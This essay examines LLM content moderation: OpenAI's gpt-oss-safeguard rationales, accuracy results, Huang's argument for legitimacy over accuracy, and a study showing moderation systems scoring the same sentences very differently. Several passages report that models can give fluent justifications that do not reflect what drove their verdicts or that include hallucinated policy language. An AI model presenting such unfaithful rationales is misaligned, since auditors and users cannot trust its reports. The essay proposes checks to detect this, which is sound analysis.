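OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which applies a platform's written policy, can produce reasons at two points. It first writes out its reasoning, then returns a verdict in the format the platform requested. The verdict can come with the rules it applied and a short rationale. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives this example rationale: "Content compares a protected class to animals, which is dehumanizing."

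The guide says the model can "tell you why it made the decision it made", but it also advises platforms to have the model decide first and then justify the decision briefly. Only reasoning produced before the decision could have influenced it, so an auditor should check whether the justification matches that reasoning. The guide also says that asking for rationales makes the model reason more carefully, but gives no measurements to support this.

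OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) is more cautious, warning that the model's reasoning can contain hallucinated content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy it was asked to apply. OpenAI didn't directly train the reasoning to look a certain way, because it wants people to be able to use the reasoning to understand the model. This is sensible, but it means a platform has to check the reasoning before showing it to users.

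A program can easily confirm that every rule the model cites exists in the policy. The platform can then delete a cited rule and see whether the verdict changes. This second check helps because models can repeat a policy's terms without applying them, as Chance and Chang found with definitions of reclaimed slurs.

OpenAI's accuracy figures are another reason to keep people involved. In an internal test with several policies at once, the larger version got every label right for 46.3 percent of texts, compared with 43.2 percent for the general model GPT-5-thinking. This test is strict because one wrong label fails the whole text. On ToxicChat, a public set of user messages to a chatbot, the larger version had an F1 of 79.3 percent. The user guide recommends having a way to send ambiguous cases to manual review.

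### Whether good public reasons are enough

Some disagreements about moderation have no correct answer, so no dataset can supply one for every hard case. Tao Huang's *Content Moderation by LLM* (2024) argues that platforms should therefore aim for legitimacy, meaning decisions that people have good grounds to accept, instead of treating accuracy as the main goal. Huang points to the US Supreme Court, where 26 of the 43 free speech cases decided in the 20 years to June 2024 had dissenting opinions.

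Huang would still judge moderation of easy cases by accuracy, speed and transparency, but in hard cases would look at the quality of the reasons and whether users can take part in the process. On this view, language models are more useful for writing explanations and separating hard cases from easy ones than for raising accuracy.

Supporters of this position can add that human moderators also explain their decisions afterwards, and nobody can inspect what actually caused those decisions. We judge a court's ruling by its published reasons, not by the judge's private thoughts. Asking more of software could look like a double standard.

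A court's published reasons are useful partly because lawyers can use them to predict the next ruling and can object if the court ignores them. If a model's stated reasons don't affect its verdicts, users can't rely on them in this way, and an engineer who trusts them may correct the wrong fault. Human moderators can also be wrong about their own motives, but each handles a limited number of posts. A platform that relies on one model will repeat the same hidden mistake wherever it uses that model.

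#### Different systems, different verdicts

The choice of model can matter as much as the published rule. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (2025) compared seven systems, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Perspective API and moderation tools from OpenAI and Mistral. Fasching and Lelkes generated more than 1.3 million sentences by combining 125 groups with set phrases, so that many sentences differed only in the group they named. For 98 of the groups, the systems' average scores for hateful sentences had a standard deviation above 0.2 on a 0-to-1 scale.

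Some of this variation arises because the systems use the scale differently. Hateful sentences about "woke people" averaged 0.94 on Mistral's moderation tool and 0.42 on OpenAI's, but both averages were above the tools' thresholds for flagging text, which are about 0.63 for Mistral and 0.40 for OpenAI.

When sentences praised a group while using a slur for it, the systems' scores differed too much for different scales to explain. With slurs for Black people, Claude scored these sentences between 0.86 and 1.00, and OpenAI's tool scored them between 0.02 and 0.14. For positive sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan, Mistral's tool scored above 0.99 and OpenAI's scored 0.03. Fasching and Lelkes infer that some systems give most weight to the slur or the group, and others to the sentiment of the whole sentence.

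A fluent explanation could defend either approach. One system's explanation could be that the slur demeans people regardless of the rest of the sentence, and another's that the sentence expresses approval. A platform that changed suppliers might reverse its decisions without changing its rules, and users would get a plausible explanation each time. Under Huang's argument, people can reasonably disagree about such sentences, but it is hard to call a platform's decisions legitimate if they depend on a supplier that its users have never heard of.

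The systems date from 2024 or earlier, and Fasching and Lelkes deliberately gave the language models no definition of hate speech. A detailed policy would probably narrow the gaps. A platform could test this by running two systems under the same policy and sending the posts they disagree about to a person. This is also an easy way to find the hard cases that Huang wants people to discuss. It would miss posts that both systems get wrong for the same reason, so reviewers should also check a random sample of posts the systems agree on.
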